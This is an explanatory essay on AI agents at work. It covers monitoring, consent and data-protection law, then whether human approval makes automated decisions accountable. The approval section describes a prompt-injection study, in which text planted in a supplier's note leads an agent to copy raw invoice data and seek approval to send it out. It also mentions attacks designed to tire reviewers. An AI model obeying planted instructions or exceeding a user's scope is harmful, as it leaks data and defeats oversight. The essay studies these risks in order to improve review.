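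The fourth kind comes from supervising the agents. A log that shows what an agent did will usually also show whom it dealt with and what they wrote. Microsoft's compliance software, Purview, records when an employee uses Copilot and which files it drew on, and authorised staff can search the text of her prompts. Spain's data protection authority has warned employers about such records. According to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*, under the authority's guidance a person who asks for her data may be entitled to prompts and other intermediate records that mention her.

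A fuller log of an agent's actions makes the agent easier to hold accountable, but it also reveals more about the staff. In *Innovation opportunities*, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), treats how much personal information is needed to govern an agent as a question for further research.

### Why consent is rarely free

Consent can make permissible an act that would otherwise wrong someone, such as a surgeon cutting a patient. But it does so only if the person could have refused, knew roughly what she was agreeing to and was agreeing for herself. Critics of workplace monitoring argue that employees' consent tends to meet none of these conditions.

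An employee's signature is poor evidence that she accepts monitoring if she needs the job to pay her rent and might lose it by refusing. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued in *Coercion* (1987) that a proposal coerces someone when it threatens to leave her worse off than she has a right to be. On this view, telling an employee to install a tracker or be dismissed can be coercive if she took the job on other terms, but requiring the tracker can be a legitimate condition of a job offer to an applicant with other options.

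One objection is that this argument would also void all employment contracts, since people accept their hours and wages because they need the money too. Few would accept that conclusion, and rightly, but the law doesn't leave hours and wages entirely to consent either. It sets minimum wages and limits working time, partly because an employee may not be able to bargain well on her own. The comparison therefore supports similar limits on monitoring, within which an employee could still consent.

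Employees also differ in how much they depend on their employer. Meta's engineers are well paid and many could find other work, and more than 1,800 employees felt able to sign a petition against the programme. In *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (Bussewitz, 2026), Wilneida Negrón of the workers' organisation Coworker says that more intrusive data collection is often tested on the workers with the least power. Yet even at Meta, staff had to decide whether to object in a week when the company was choosing whom to lay off.

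Employees often have no option to refuse monitoring. Bosworth's answer left Meta's American staff to choose between accepting the software and resigning. A signed consent form in those circumstances shows only that the employee has read it.

The employee also can't know all the uses of her data when she signs. Bussewitz describes an investigation by three American universities that found common monitoring programs had shared workers' names, email addresses and other data with hundreds of outside companies without clearly disclosing it. Future uses of training data are especially hard to predict. A recording of an employee filling in a spreadsheet might improve a model's use of menus this year and help an agent take over her job later. Business Insider reported in 2025 that the AI company xAI had asked staff to film their faces to train its models, and that some declined. The consent form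 gave xAI perpetual access to the footage.

Even a rich and well-informed employee can't consent for other people. If she lets an agent read her inbox, it also reads a colleague's account of his divorce and a complaint in which a customer mentions an illness. This is probably the hardest part of the argument to answer, because it applies even if nothing is wrong with the employee's own choice.

### Notice, opt-outs, payment and unions

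Employers can reply that these are faults in how companies ask for consent, and that companies can correct them. The simplest correction is to tell employees about the monitoring. Someone who knows that software records her screen can keep her banking off it, and secret monitoring is worse than open monitoring in almost every respect. But employees who know about a practice haven't necessarily agreed to it. Meta told its staff about its programme, which they couldn't stop, and left them to protect themselves from it.

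A right to opt out without penalty does more to make consent free. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, gives an example in its 2020 guidelines on consent. A film crew wants to shoot in part of an office, and the employer asks the people who sit there for permission. They can consent freely because anyone who refuses gets an equivalent desk elsewhere for the day and is not penalised.

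Most monitoring differs from the film crew example. In 2024 the ICO ordered Serco Leisure to stop using facial recognition and fingerprints to check the attendance of more than 2,000 employees. The company had not offered them a clear alternative, and the regulator doubted that they would feel able to say no. An employer could do better by offering everyone a swipe card and hiding each person's choice from her manager. Meta's 30-minute pause was a much weaker option. The employee had to foresee each sensitive moment, and pausing the recording on her own computer didn't protect messages she had sent to a colleague who was still being recorded.

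Paying employees for recordings of their work is fairer in one way, because if recordings of skilled people are valuable, those people have a good claim to a share of the value. But if the online kitchenware shop offers £50 a month to anyone who lets a vendor record her screen, a well-paid manager has a real choice, while a warehouse worker who is behind on her rent may feel she has to accept. Banning the offer would leave her £50 a month poorer, so it is better to limit what the vendor may collect, whatever it pays. The payment also goes to her, even though some of the recorded information belongs to her colleagues and customers.

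Collective agreement is the strongest reply to the argument from dependence. A union can refuse without any one member risking her job, can hire someone who understands the software, and can renegotiate when the uses change. It also represents most of the colleagues whose messages the agent will read. In Germany, if employees have elected a works council to represent them, the employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology designed to monitor behaviour or performance. German courts apply this rule to any technology capable of such monitoring, whatever its purpose.

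Under a collective agreement, a majority can still give up the privacy of a minority, and customers have no vote. In December 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about a German company that had loaded employees' data into Workday's personnel software to test it. The court held that an agreement with a works council must meet the ordinary requirements of data protection law and that judges can fully review whether it does. Such agreements have limited reach in the United States, because only about 6% of private-sector employees belong to a union.

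### What European law asks instead

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which Britain has kept in a slightly different form, requires an employer to have one of six lawful bases before it uses personal data. One is consent, which must be freely given and should not be the basis where there is a clear imbalance between the parties. The European Data Protection Board therefore considers consent problematic for most data processing at work. It accepts exceptions, such as when a film crew records in an office and employees who don't want to be filmed can sit elsewhere without penalty. Employees can also withdraw consent at any time, which is hard to honour once a model has been trained on their data.

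Private employers usually rely on "legitimate interests" instead. This involves three steps, and the employer should work through them before the monitoring starts.

1. It identifies a specific and lawful purpose, such as preventing theft from a stockroom.
2. It asks whether the monitoring is necessary for that purpose. If a less intrusive method would work about as well, the monitoring fails.
3. It weighs its interest against the interests and rights of everyone whose data it uses, including what they would reasonably expect.

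The employee can object afterwards, and the employer must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. The test is useful because the employer has to justify the monitoring and can't just rely on the employee's signed consent. Its weakness is that the employer carries out the assessment itself, and often nobody outside the organization sees it until a regulator asks.

### Bărbulescu's messages

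*Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017) is the leading European human rights case on employers reading employees' messages. Bogdan Bărbulescu handled sales for a company in Bucharest, which had him open a Yahoo Messenger account to answer customers. The company banned personal use of its computers, and in July 2007 it recorded his messages for about a week. When he denied using the account for personal purposes, the company produced a 45-page transcript that included intimate messages to his fiancée. It later dismissed him.

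The Romanian courts sided with the employer, but the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights held by 11 votes to six that they had failed to protect the employee's right to private life. It said an employer's instructions "cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero". National courts must consider whether the employee had advance notice of the monitoring, how far it went and how many people saw the results, what justified it, whether something less intrusive would have worked, how it affected the employee, and what safeguards he had. An employer needs a stronger reason to read the content of messages than to record when the employee sent them.

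Under the court's ruling, a company with clear warnings and a real suspicion of fraud could still read staff messages, but the employer could not treat its ban on personal use as permission to read everything. The case involved one employee, one account and a person reading a transcript. An AI agent reads the content of every message by default, because it can't do its job from the dates and times alone. The distinction between content and traffic therefore gives less protection than it did in 2007.

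### Amazon's scanners

Amazon's French warehouses are the clearest example of applying the legitimate-interests test to constant measurement. They used handheld scanners and ordinary statistics, with no AI agent. Every scan produced data on the worker's productivity, inactivity and quality of work. The warehouses had 6,200 employees and 21,000 temporary workers in 2019, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*.

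In December 2023 the French regulator, the CNIL, fined Amazon €32 million. In *Employee monitoring* (2024), the CNIL accepted that the demands of the business justified the workers' scanners, but it objected to three indicators. One flagged an error when a worker stored an item less than 1.25 seconds after scanning the previous one, another flagged gaps of one to ten minutes between scans, and the third flagged gaps of ten minutes or more. The CNIL thought employees might have to justify every pause, and that Amazon already had enough real-time information to manage quality and safety.

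France's highest administrative court, the Council of State, disagreed with the CNIL about the indicators and cut the fine to €15 million in December 2025. PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* explains the court's reasons. The court found that the speed indicator was there to catch storage mistakes and did not push anyone to work faster. It also found that the idle-time indicator ignored ordinary short pauses because it started only after ten minutes. It took the remaining indicator to cover only the moments just before and after scheduled breaks, which is much narrower than the CNIL's description.

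Amazon still lost on storage, because it kept every indicator for every worker for 31 days and could not show why it needed to. The CNIL had pointed out that a supervisor who wants to help a struggling worker can use live data, and that weekly totals are enough for appraisals and training. Amazon also did not contest that it had failed to inform temporary workers properly.

The court's view of the idle-time indicator is questionable, since a worker who spends 11 minutes in the toilet may still have to explain the gap. But the ruling is useful to employers because it distinguishes measuring something from keeping the measurements. This distinction matters for AI agents because their builders often want them to store everything in case it helps later.

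### An agent that reads the sales team's email

In January 2026 the ICO published a report on AI agents, which it describes as early thinking, not guidance or a statement of formal expectations. According to the ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, an organisation remains responsible for what its agents do with personal information, and should not give them access to data "just because it might be useful in the future". Some people the ICO consulted said that agents work better with more context. The regulator accepts that limiting access may restrict what agents can do, but still expects companies to build tools to control that access.

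Suppose the kitchenware shop has eight employees who sell to hotels and restaurants, and it wants an agent to read these employees' email, update customer records and draft replies. The result of the three-step test depends on how the shop sets up the agent.

| Step | Narrow version | Wide version |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Make sure no customer enquiry goes unanswered | "Improve sales performance" |
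| Necessity | Reads only threads with customers who have an open enquiry | Reads every mailbox, including old and private messages |
| Balance | Drafts replies, deletes its summaries when the enquiry closes, and plays no part in appraisals | Keeps everything and ranks the staff each week |

The narrow version would very likely pass, because salespeople generally expect colleagues to see a customer's messages when they are on holiday, and the customer wants an answer. The shop should still consider whether a shared inbox with automatic reminders would be enough, since it may then not need an agent to read anything. The wide version would probably fail at the second step, because the shop can sell saucepans without reading a salesperson's messages to her union representative.

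The boundary between the two is easy to cross after the assessment is finished. A month later the sales manager asks the agent, "Who on my team takes longest to reply?" The agent already has the data and answers in seconds, where a human assistant might have hesitated or at least needed an afternoon. The manager has now used the email for a purpose that the shop never assessed or told staff about. A policy against such questions helps, but giving the manager no access to the agent's records is safer.

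A salesperson might mention chemotherapy when she rearranges a meeting, and the agent could use this to explain her falling sales. Using data about health, religion or union membership requires an extra legal condition, such as explicit consent. The ICO says this consent will be hard to obtain unless people have a genuine choice, and suggests technical measures that restrict what an agent can infer. It also wants a formal impact assessment before any deployment that poses a high risk to people's information.

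Customers need to know too. The ICO calls it "invisible processing" when people don't know that anyone is using their information, which prevents them from exercising their rights. The shop could make a modest start by adding a line to its privacy notice and another at the foot of each email. The regulator is less sure how a company with many agents could keep track of them all. It suggests that companies may need "supervisor agents", which would also read a good deal of information about staff.

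Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* highlights employees who experiment with agents on their own. If one of the eight salespeople connects her mailbox to an assistant she found online, the other seven lose some privacy without any decision by the employer.

### Emotion recognition and the duty to inform

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions from biometric data, such as the face or voice, even if the workers consent. The only exceptions are for medical or safety reasons. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

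Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban covers software that judges a call-centre worker's mood from her voice or how she types, but not from the words she writes, because text is not biometric data. An agent at an Irish branch of the kitchenware shop could therefore label a salesperson's emails "frustrated" without breaking the ban, though the shop would struggle to justify this under the GDPR. Workers seem to have as much reason to object to mood analysis of their words as of their voice or typing. The Platform Work Directive protects app-based workers more broadly by barring platforms from processing any data on their emotional state or private conversations.

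The Act also requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. High-risk systems include AI that monitors and evaluates performance, or that allocates tasks based on individual behaviour. Like the Act's other duties for high-risk employment systems, this one will apply from December 2027. It doesn't give workers a veto, but in countries with strong works councils, the information may allow the council to use powers it already has. An email agent that only drafts replies probably wouldn't count as high-risk, but it probably would once the manager began using it to compare staff.

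### Notice in the United States

American employers have much more freedom. Federal wiretap law generally allows a recording if one party to the conversation consents, and employers can usually read messages stored on their own systems. New York, Connecticut and Delaware require notice of electronic monitoring. A New York employer must tell new staff in writing that it may monitor their calls, email and internet use at any time, get them to acknowledge this and post the notice where they can see it. The fine for a first violation is at most $500. The law does not require the monitoring to be necessary, which is why Meta could start its programme in the United States. Platformer reports that European privacy law and worker protections kept the programme out of Europe.

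Illinois's biometric privacy law requires a written release before a company collects fingerprints, face scans or voiceprints. For employees, it defines this as a release signed "as a condition of employment". The law therefore allows the kind of pressure that makes employees' consent doubtful in Europe.

California's law is closer to Europe's. Its privacy statute has covered employees fully since 2023, and new rules on automated decisions apply from January 2027. An employer that uses technology to replace, or substantially replace, human judgement in decisions about hiring, pay, work assignments or dismissal must give notice beforehand, explain the decision on request and often let people opt out. It can avoid offering the opt-out in some cases, for example by letting people appeal to someone with authority to change the result. These rights apply to decisions, so they would do little for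 an employee whose keystrokes are used only to train a model.

California law better protects the other people in the conversation. It forbids recording a confidential conversation unless everyone in it agrees, and a person whose rights are violated can claim $5,000 per violation without proving a loss. The law has led to lawsuits over AI note-takers, which join online meetings, record them and write summaries.

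In August 2025 Justin Brewer sued Otter.ai, whose note-taker had joined a Zoom call he was on. Brewer, who had no Otter account, alleges that the company recorded him without his permission, leaves its customers to get everyone else's consent, and uses the recordings to train its models. In *Cruz v. Fireflies.AI*, filed in December 2025, an Illinois woman alleges that another note-taker collected her voiceprint in a meeting without the written release the state requires. The two lawsuits give courts a chance to address the problem of a colleague who never agreed to the note-taker.

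An earlier ruling, in *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), concerned customers of companies including Verizon, who complained that Google's call-centre AI had listened to their calls. Google argued in effect that it was the companies' tool, like a tape recorder. Judge Rita Lin, who is also hearing the case against Workday, let the claim proceed because the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Google was capable of using the calls to improve its own models. On that reasoning, a vendor that can't use recordings for itself is safer than one that merely promises not to, and an employer choosing an AI note-taker would do well to ask whether the vendor is able to use the recordings.

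### What monitoring does to performance and stress

There is only weak evidence that monitoring helps employers, though much of the legal argument assumes that it does and that the law has to balance this benefit against the harm to employees. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance, and counterproductive work behavior* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined results from 70 independent samples. It expressed each effect as a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

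| Outcome | Correlation with monitoring |
|---|---|
| Performance | −0.01 |
| Stress | 0.11 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 |
| Counterproductive behaviour, such as breaking rules | 0.09 |

The harms are real but small. If half of a workforce is monitored, a correlation of 0.11 between monitoring and stress means a monitored worker picked at random would be more stressed than an unmonitored one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if monitoring made no difference. Some of the studies are surveys, which can't show whether monitoring causes the stress or employers monitor stressful jobs more closely.

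A second meta-analysis, by Ravid, White, Tomczak and colleagues (2023), covered 94 samples and more than 23,000 people. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* also found no evidence that monitoring improves performance. Monitored workers were more stressed however the employer designed the monitoring, but they had better attitudes towards it when it was open and less invasive. Giving notice is therefore worthwhile, even though it can't replace consent.

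Some kinds of monitoring can work even if the average effect is near zero. In *Cleaning House*, a study of 392 American restaurants, Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2015) found that revenue rose by about 7% after the introduction of software that flagged likely theft by waiting staff, apparently because staff put more effort into selling. That software looked for one specific problem. Timing everything can do worse, because the measure may leave out what matters. Bussewitz describes a pharmacist, Lannie Duong, whose managers tracked her appointments and then told her to spend less time with patients. The length of her appointments didn't show that many of her patients had several chronic conditions, or that she often needed an interpreter.

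Under the legitimate-interests test, an employer therefore can't simply assert that watching staff makes them productive. It should be able to point to a particular problem, as the restaurants could, or to results from its own trial.

Nearly all of these studies predate AI agents. *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) is closer to the case of agents. In its experiments, people who believed an algorithm was monitoring them felt less autonomy than people who believed a human was, and in a brainstorming task they complained more and came up with fewer ideas. The difference shrank when the researchers presented the monitoring as a way to help participants improve rather than to evaluate them. Employers could try the same approach with an agent that coaches staff, but they would have to keep its records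 away from whoever decides on pay and dismissal.

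## Does human approval make automated decisions accountable?

Human approval makes an automated decision accountable only if the reviewer can recognise a bad recommendation and is free to reject it. In experiments, people often approve software recommendations, including harmful actions and biased choices of job applicants. Better information improves their decisions, while long runs of requests seem to make them worse. European law requires more than token approval, but it doesn't specify how many errors a reviewer has to catch.

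### Why have a person check at all

The simplest reason to have a person approve an automated decision is that she may catch mistakes. At the online kitchenware shop, a support worker who looked at the £90 refund before it went out could have noticed that two customers shared a name. She may also know things the software doesn't, as Andon Labs staff did when they told Luna about earlier warnings given to the employee who was late.

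A reviewer also gives the affected person someone to appeal to. Suppose a customer who spent the past week in hospital returns a kettle on day 31 of a 30-day return period, and the shop's agent refuses a refund. The agent has applied the policy correctly, but a person can hear her reason and make an exception. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, similarly considers human judgement indispensable in ambiguous lending cases.

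A language model might handle the hospital letter well too, so the argument for a person can't rest entirely on her being kinder or better informed. *Better Together*, an article on the EU's AI Act, adds that AI systems can't be liable, and that human overseers are meant to make accountability possible. A manager can ask the person who approved a decision to explain it, and someone who expects that question has a reason to take care. But this works only if she had a real chance to decide otherwise, because without one she may just take the blame for what the software did.

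### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs the relevant facts, time to read them and enough knowledge to judge them. She also needs the authority to refuse, without suffering for using it. TechDispatch's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes several organisations that appointed reviewers without giving them these things.

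Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much support they got. Advisers could override it, but they had too many cases, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia, the Robodebt scheme compared welfare claimants' reported earnings with their tax records and issued debt notices when the figures differed. Employees were responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without proper review because their targets rewarded volume over accuracy.

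Neither program was an AI agent, but the problems had little to do with the technology. An employer can also unintentionally penalise refusals. If the kitchenware shop judges its support worker by cases closed per hour, and approving takes one click while refusing requires a written paragraph, each refusal makes her look slower.

Reviewers can also lose competence. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that the more an automated system does, the less practice its operator gets for when she needs to take over. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the same is happening to people who supervise AI agents. They recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and preserving their skills in the work itself. The shop could preserve those skills by having support workers handle some refunds from start to finish. The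 evidence about agents in particular is still early, but following the advice takes little effort.

### Choosing applicants with biased advice

Experiments on hiring have tested whether reviewers correct biased software. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people in the United States to shortlist applicants for 16 occupations. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three. Two applicants were white, two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. The researchers had checked beforehand that the four qualified applicants had work histories of similar quality.

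Without AI recommendations, participants chose white and non-white applicants at similar rates. When a simulated AI recommended only white or only non-white applicants for a well-paid job, about 90% of shortlists favoured the recommended group. When the AI showed a milder bias, based on tests of real language models, participants reproduced it almost exactly. Even people who thought the advice was poor followed it in some conditions.

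These results look like automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, but no single choice was clearly a mistake. The four applicants were about equally good, so following the AI was an easy way to break a tie. The discrimination shows up only across many shortlists, and a recruiter sees one at a time. An employer therefore shouldn't rely on recruiters to notice it, and should compare selection rates across all its applicants.

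The participants came from an online research panel, and most had little hiring experience. Aylin Caliskan, the study's senior author, said that real hiring data is almost impossible to get (University of Washington, *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds*, 2025).

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and a Spanish university recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Participants chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a job or a loan, and earned more if a chosen applicant had done well at a real task. One group had no AI, another had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and mildly favoured Germans. The researchers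 warned the third group that relying on its AI might lead them to discriminate.

The warning seems to have had little effect, because participants were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. People favoured women when choosing alone, showed no gender preference with the fair AI, and favoured men with the generic AI.

Yet these professionals did not follow the AI closely. Even when it graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following it. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice. The figure may differ from the 90% in the American experiment because these applicants varied in education, income and interview score, which gave participants reasons to disagree with the AI. But a reviewer who often overrides the software isn't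 necessarily correcting it. Some of these participants overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences, and the biased AI still changed who got chosen.

Expertise doesn't reliably solve the problem either. TechDispatch cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, regardless of their experience.

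### Approving what an agent does

One difficulty with approving an agent's actions is that a request may look harmless by itself. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so someone who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

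The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and varied what the approval screen showed.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
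| The same facts, organised to show the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Organising it better may have helped further, but with 20 people per screen, that additional gain could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, reviewers approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests and took twice as long as with the plainest one.

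Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people with no professional software background supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action allowed 40% of those seven. Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, because people may have welcomed the extra help. For example, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which was out of scope. That explanation is harder to apply to the 35% who let it read private messages.

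Another group in the same study set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. When the assistant then asked about an out-of-scope action, they approved it 67% of the time. They may have done so because setting a rule made them feel the matter was under control, though Yan did not test this.

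People also develop approval fatigue, which means they stop examining new requests after approving many. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. This proves little by itself, since most requests are probably safe. Anthropic commissioned a more informative test, in which an outside firm hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, without telling them, replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

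Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The company was justifying its decision to replace most approval requests with that check, and the testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not risking their own work, but the gap is still very large. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the automated check missed, so adding a tired human reviewer would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped by less than one percentage point.

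Some users let agents act without asking for approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports about agents working with files. Weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had let the agent act without asking. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A program that stops asking after 50 approvals in a row may therefore be relying on approvals from someone who had stopped reading the requests. Attackers can also exploit this fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work by Google DeepMind anticipating attacks designed to wear reviewers down.

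People do examine some requests. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans its agent submits before starting work. Users see one plan per task, and it concerns something they care about, whereas they may see 40 permission requests in an afternoon. Asking less often, about larger choices, probably makes better use of a reviewer's attention.

### Six hundred actions a day

Suppose a company's agents take 600 actions a day and 2% of them are wrong, which makes 12 errors. One reviewer spends 20 seconds on each action and catches a quarter of the errors, so she misses nine.

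Another reviewer spends the same three hours and 20 minutes on the 60 actions that look riskiest, which gives her 200 seconds for each. Suppose she catches 80% of the errors she sees. The number she catches then depends on how many of the 12 errors are among those 60 actions.

| How the company picks the 60 | Errors among them | Errors she catches |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.2 | about 1 |
| Well enough to include half the errors | 6 | about 5 |
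| Well enough to include three quarters | 9 | about 7 |

She matches the reviewer who glances at everything only if her pile contains about 3.75 errors, which is 31% of all errors in 10% of the actions. The company must therefore be about three times better than chance at choosing actions that contain errors. That seems achievable if errors have recognisable signs, such as two customers with the same name. But a company that ranks refunds by size will send her the largest ones, which may be no more likely to be wrong.

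Doing so may still be right, because some errors do more harm than others. Stopping one mistaken payment of £5,000 prevents a larger loss than stopping three of £20. But ranking errors only by the money lost would leave out an email that sends a customer's address to a stranger, so the company has to decide which harms it cares about before ranking them.

The assumption that a glance catches a quarter of errors may also be too high. If the first reviewer caught 13.6%, the rate in Anthropic's test, she would stop fewer than two errors a day, and at 5% she would usually stop none or one. The volunteers tested by Hossain and colleagues did better, refusing 45% of unsafe requests even with the plainest screen. However, half of the requests they reviewed were unsafe, and people probably check less carefully when 98 in 100 are fine.

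Reviewers also refuse legitimate requests: with the plainest screen, those volunteers turned down about 8% of them. At that rate, the reviewer who glances at all 600 actions would wrongly block 49 of the 588 correct ones while stopping three errors. In practice she would probably refuse fewer, for the same reason that she would catch fewer errors.

Selective review leaves 540 actions a day unchecked. The company could use a few of the reviewer's 60 checks on actions chosen at random from the rest, to find out what its ranking misses. It also needs to tell people affected by unchecked actions how to reach someone who can reverse them.

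### When a person's involvement counts in law

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Rejecting a job application would normally qualify, while refusing to refund a kettle very likely would not. An organisation may make such decisions by software alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

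An employer could try to get around the word "solely" by having a clerk approve everything. European regulators say in their guidelines that human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The Amsterdam court reasoned similarly when it found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part in closing drivers' accounts. A recruiter who rejects the bottom 300 of 400 ranked applications without opening them would probably fail this test too.

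In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring company. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated it, the company explained its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision.

The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have struggled to get an explanation from anyone, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would have had no duty under Article 22.

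Under the ruling, a vendor that scores job applicants in Europe may legally be making the hiring decision even if a recruiter sends every rejection, depending on how recruiters use the scores. If recruiters regularly interview people with low scores, the vendor has a good argument that they don't draw strongly on the scores. Recording how often recruiters depart from the ranking would therefore help an employer show that its review is real. That figure isn't conclusive, though, as shown by the professionals in Italy and Germany who often ignored the discriminatory AI.

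The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the rule in the UK by replacing Article 22 with provisions that allow software alone to make most significant decisions, provided that the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health information. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone assessing whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far profiling produced the decision.

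Under the British approach, a person reviews the decision after someone complains. A reviewer who reads one complaint, with the customer's explanation in front of her, is better placed to spot an error than someone approving her four-hundredth case of the day. But the decision takes effect before the review. A rejected applicant has to realise that something went wrong and find the energy to object, and by then the employer may have filled the job.

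Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, interpret and override the output, and stop the system. This duty will apply to hiring systems from December 2027.

Article 14 covers much of what a reviewer needs, and employers must separately ensure that overseers have competence, training and authority. But Article 14 doesn't set a maximum number of cases per hour or a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. Awareness of automation bias may help less than legislators hoped, since participants in the study by Gaudeul and colleagues followed the discriminatory AI despite an explicit warning. Mitchell and colleagues similarly complain that governance rules list what overseers should be able to do but barely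 address whether they realistically can.

### Does requiring review make things worse?

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that requiring human oversight can do harm. People can't reliably correct algorithms, so the requirement creates a false sense of security, which lets agencies adopt flawed systems and "shirk accountability" for the results. Without the promise of a human check, an agency might have had to ask whether it should use the algorithm at all.

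The hiring experiments support the part of this argument about human ability. The University of Washington researchers likewise conclude, in Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, that rules calling for a human in the loop fall short. Robodebt fits the rest, because staff were formally responsible for checking the notices while wrong ones kept going out. Green was writing about governments, but private employers have much the same incentive, because adding an "approve" button is cheaper than fixing or abandoning a hiring tool.

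One reply to Green is that the evidence counts more against badly designed review than against review in general. Reviewers given fuller information approved 32.5% of unsafe requests instead of 55%, and users who rarely refuse a permission request often reject a plan. TechDispatch takes this view, accepting that oversight is often symbolic but setting out conditions under which it can work. It also argues that oversight should complement careful testing and never excuse a defective system. This answers Green only if organisations meet the conditions, and the most important ones, such as giving reviewers enough time and no volume targets, cost money.

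Another reply is that review has purposes besides catching errors. Even if reviewers miss most mistakes, a rejected applicant benefits from having someone who must hear her and can change the result. This is a good reason to keep a right of appeal, but it doesn't justify requiring human approval before every action.

Replacing reviewers with automated checks would not resolve Green's concern either. The checks may catch far more errors, as Anthropic's did, but an agency could use them just as easily to avoid accountability. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

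Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and that the public should then be able to examine both. For a private employer, this would mean measuring how well its reviewers perform. The kitchenware shop could tell its support worker that it will occasionally plant faulty refunds in her queue, then plant 20 over a month. If she caught five, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 49%. That range is wide, but it would be enough to show that the shop shouldn't rely on her approval alone.

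## When an agent does harm, is anyone to blame, and is it the right person?

When an AI agent harms an employee, somebody is usually to blame, very often whoever decided what the agent could access and do. Some philosophers argue that machines that learn can do harm for which it would be unfair to blame anyone. That can happen, but less often than they suggest, because people can foresee the kinds of mistake an agent makes even when they can't foresee each one. Employers can also blame the wrong person, typically an employee who worked close to the agent and had little control over it.

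### A reference nobody wrote

The online kitchenware shop often gets emails from landlords and other companies asking it to confirm that somebody works there. It gives the job to an AI agent and puts an HR assistant in charge of the agent. To save time, the operations director lets the agent search every mailbox in the company.

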